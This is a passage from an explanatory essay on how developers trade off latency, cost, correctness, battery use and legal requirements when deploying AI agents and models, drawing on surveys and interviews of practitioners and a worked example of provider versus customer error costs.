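Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks in several steps. They surveyed developers between July and October 2025 and analysed the answers about 86 agents in service or in trials. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 agents. Their best-known figures come from different groups:

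| Finding | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agent may take minutes or longer | 66% | 53 survey answers |
| Team uses no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Core technical performance is the top concern | 38% | Survey |

The 75% is therefore 15 teams, which relied on A/B tests, users' feedback and monitoring instead. "Core technical performance" covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users, so the survey doesn't show how many developers would put reliability alone first. But the interviews support its importance, because teams limited what their agents could do, for example by letting them read data but not change it.

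Most of these agents could be slow because they worked in the background on tasks that would have taken people much longer. One prepared requests for insurance approval, and some ran overnight. Only 5 of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time. Of the four teams with a fixed latency limit, three had fine-tuned their own models and the fourth used techniques such as storing earlier results.

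An agent that takes minutes is useless for a live phone call, so developers mostly deploy such agents where waiting does little harm. The 66% therefore doesn't show that users in general are patient. It is also based on what developers said was tolerable, not on how users reacted to waiting. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks and events, and they advise against treating the percentages as estimates for all agents.

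For *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues interviewed 15 people who build search, recommendation and advertising systems, then surveyed 50 other practitioners. They found that in real-time services, latency and cost often act as "non-negotiable hard constraints", and teams adjust correctness to meet them. One interviewee said that more than 30% of users leave if a search takes over a second. Speed mattered much less for models that run in advance, such as one that prepares business reports on a schedule.

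The same 15 people rated correctness the most important quality, with 11 giving it the top mark. This fits with treating latency and cost as fixed limits. Once a team has required answers to arrive within a second and cost less than a set amount, it spends its time improving accuracy. Asking a team which requirement is most important may therefore not reveal which one would rule a model out.

### When the provider and the user bear different costs

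The company in the four-model example pays for computing, while its customers bear much of the cost of errors and delays. Suppose an error costs the company 2 cents to repeat the request and costs the customer 10 cents' worth of time. The company should choose C if it counts only its own costs, because 2 cents is below the break-even point of 5.5 cents. Including the customer's time raises the cost of an error to 12 cents, which makes B the better choice.

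The company bears part of this harm when customers leave, but usually not until later. A guardrail on how many customers return can bring that loss into the decision. But a team that picks its own guardrails can leave out the metric its change is likely to damage. Every team uses the same guardrails on Spotify's mobile home screen, where 58 teams ran 520 experiments in 2025.

A model that runs on a phone drains the battery, heats the phone and takes up storage space. The developer pays nothing extra for each request, so it has less reason to keep the model small. For *Model Compression in Practice* (2024), Hohman, Kery and colleagues interviewed 30 machine-learning practitioners at Apple in 2022 and found that they worked with "model budgets", which set limits on size, speed, power and other resources. A feature with a strict budget doesn't ship until its model meets that budget.

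Product leads typically divide a feature's budget among its models, because they can see everything that has to share the device. Engineers may renegotiate their share until late in development. A model gets more power if the user starts it, as with a translation app, and less if it runs unnoticed in the background. Work that can wait until the phone is charging overnight gets a looser budget. The practitioners all came from one company that sells both the phones and the software, so an outside app developer may be less careful with the battery.

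A provider can also let users decide, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their settings for how long a model thinks, although most people keep the default. Such a setting helps only people who use the product. Someone whose bank uses a model to reject their loan application has no setting to change and may never see the model.

The law may decide which requirement comes first. Wang and colleagues found that practitioners in finance treated the ability to explain a decision as a requirement, because regulators demand reasons when a bank freezes a suspicious transaction. Ten of the 15 interviewees gave fairness one of the two lowest ratings, but one who works on financial fraud gave it the highest, saying that the company would face legal action if women received lower credit scores than men with similar financial histories.
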